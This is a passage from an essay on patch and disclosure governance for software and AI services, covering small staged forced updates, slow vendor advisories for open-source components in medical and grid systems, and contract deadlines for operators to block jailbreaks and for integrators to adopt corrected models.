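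The forced change should also be as small as possible. Blocking one function or adding one filter is less likely to break a product than replacing the model. Even a small change should go to a limited group of customers first, if only for an hour. CrowdStrike's rapid files in effect always overrode its customers' choice to delay updates, and they caused the 2024 outage.

### Deadlines in contracts

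Repairs are sometimes slow because nobody has warned users that they need them. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes two open-source components whose maintainers began publishing fixes within a day of receiving reports in 2026. One is built into medical imaging systems, and its users waited seven weeks for an advisory and never got a numbered release. The other runs in electrical substations. Its fixes began appearing on 8 May, but the release and advisory came 76 days later. Until the advisories came out, an attacker could study the corrected code while most operators didn't know it mattered.

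Agarwal doesn't want hospitals and power companies to skip testing, which he says "exists for good reasons". He suggests that maintainers publish an interim warning if a fix has to appear in public before the release is ready. He wants customers to require suppliers to disclose the components in each product, monitor them for fixes and say which products a flaw affects. He also wants every customer to name a person responsible for each unfixed flaw and set a date for a decision, because he doesn't count "Waiting on vendor" as one.

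These ideas would also suit AI integrators. A contract that gives the operator a deadline for blocking jailbreaks could also give the integrator a deadline for moving to a corrected model once it is available. Large customers can probably negotiate such terms, but a small firm usually has to accept whatever a cloud platform offers.

A promise in a contract can also fail without the customer knowing. According to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026), Notion said Fireworks had promised not to keep Notion's data, but Notion's notice didn't explain why the transcripts were stored at Fireworks. Notion couldn't easily have checked that promise from outside. An integrator that knows how an attack works can more easily check whether a repair deadline was met, by trying the attack after the deadline.
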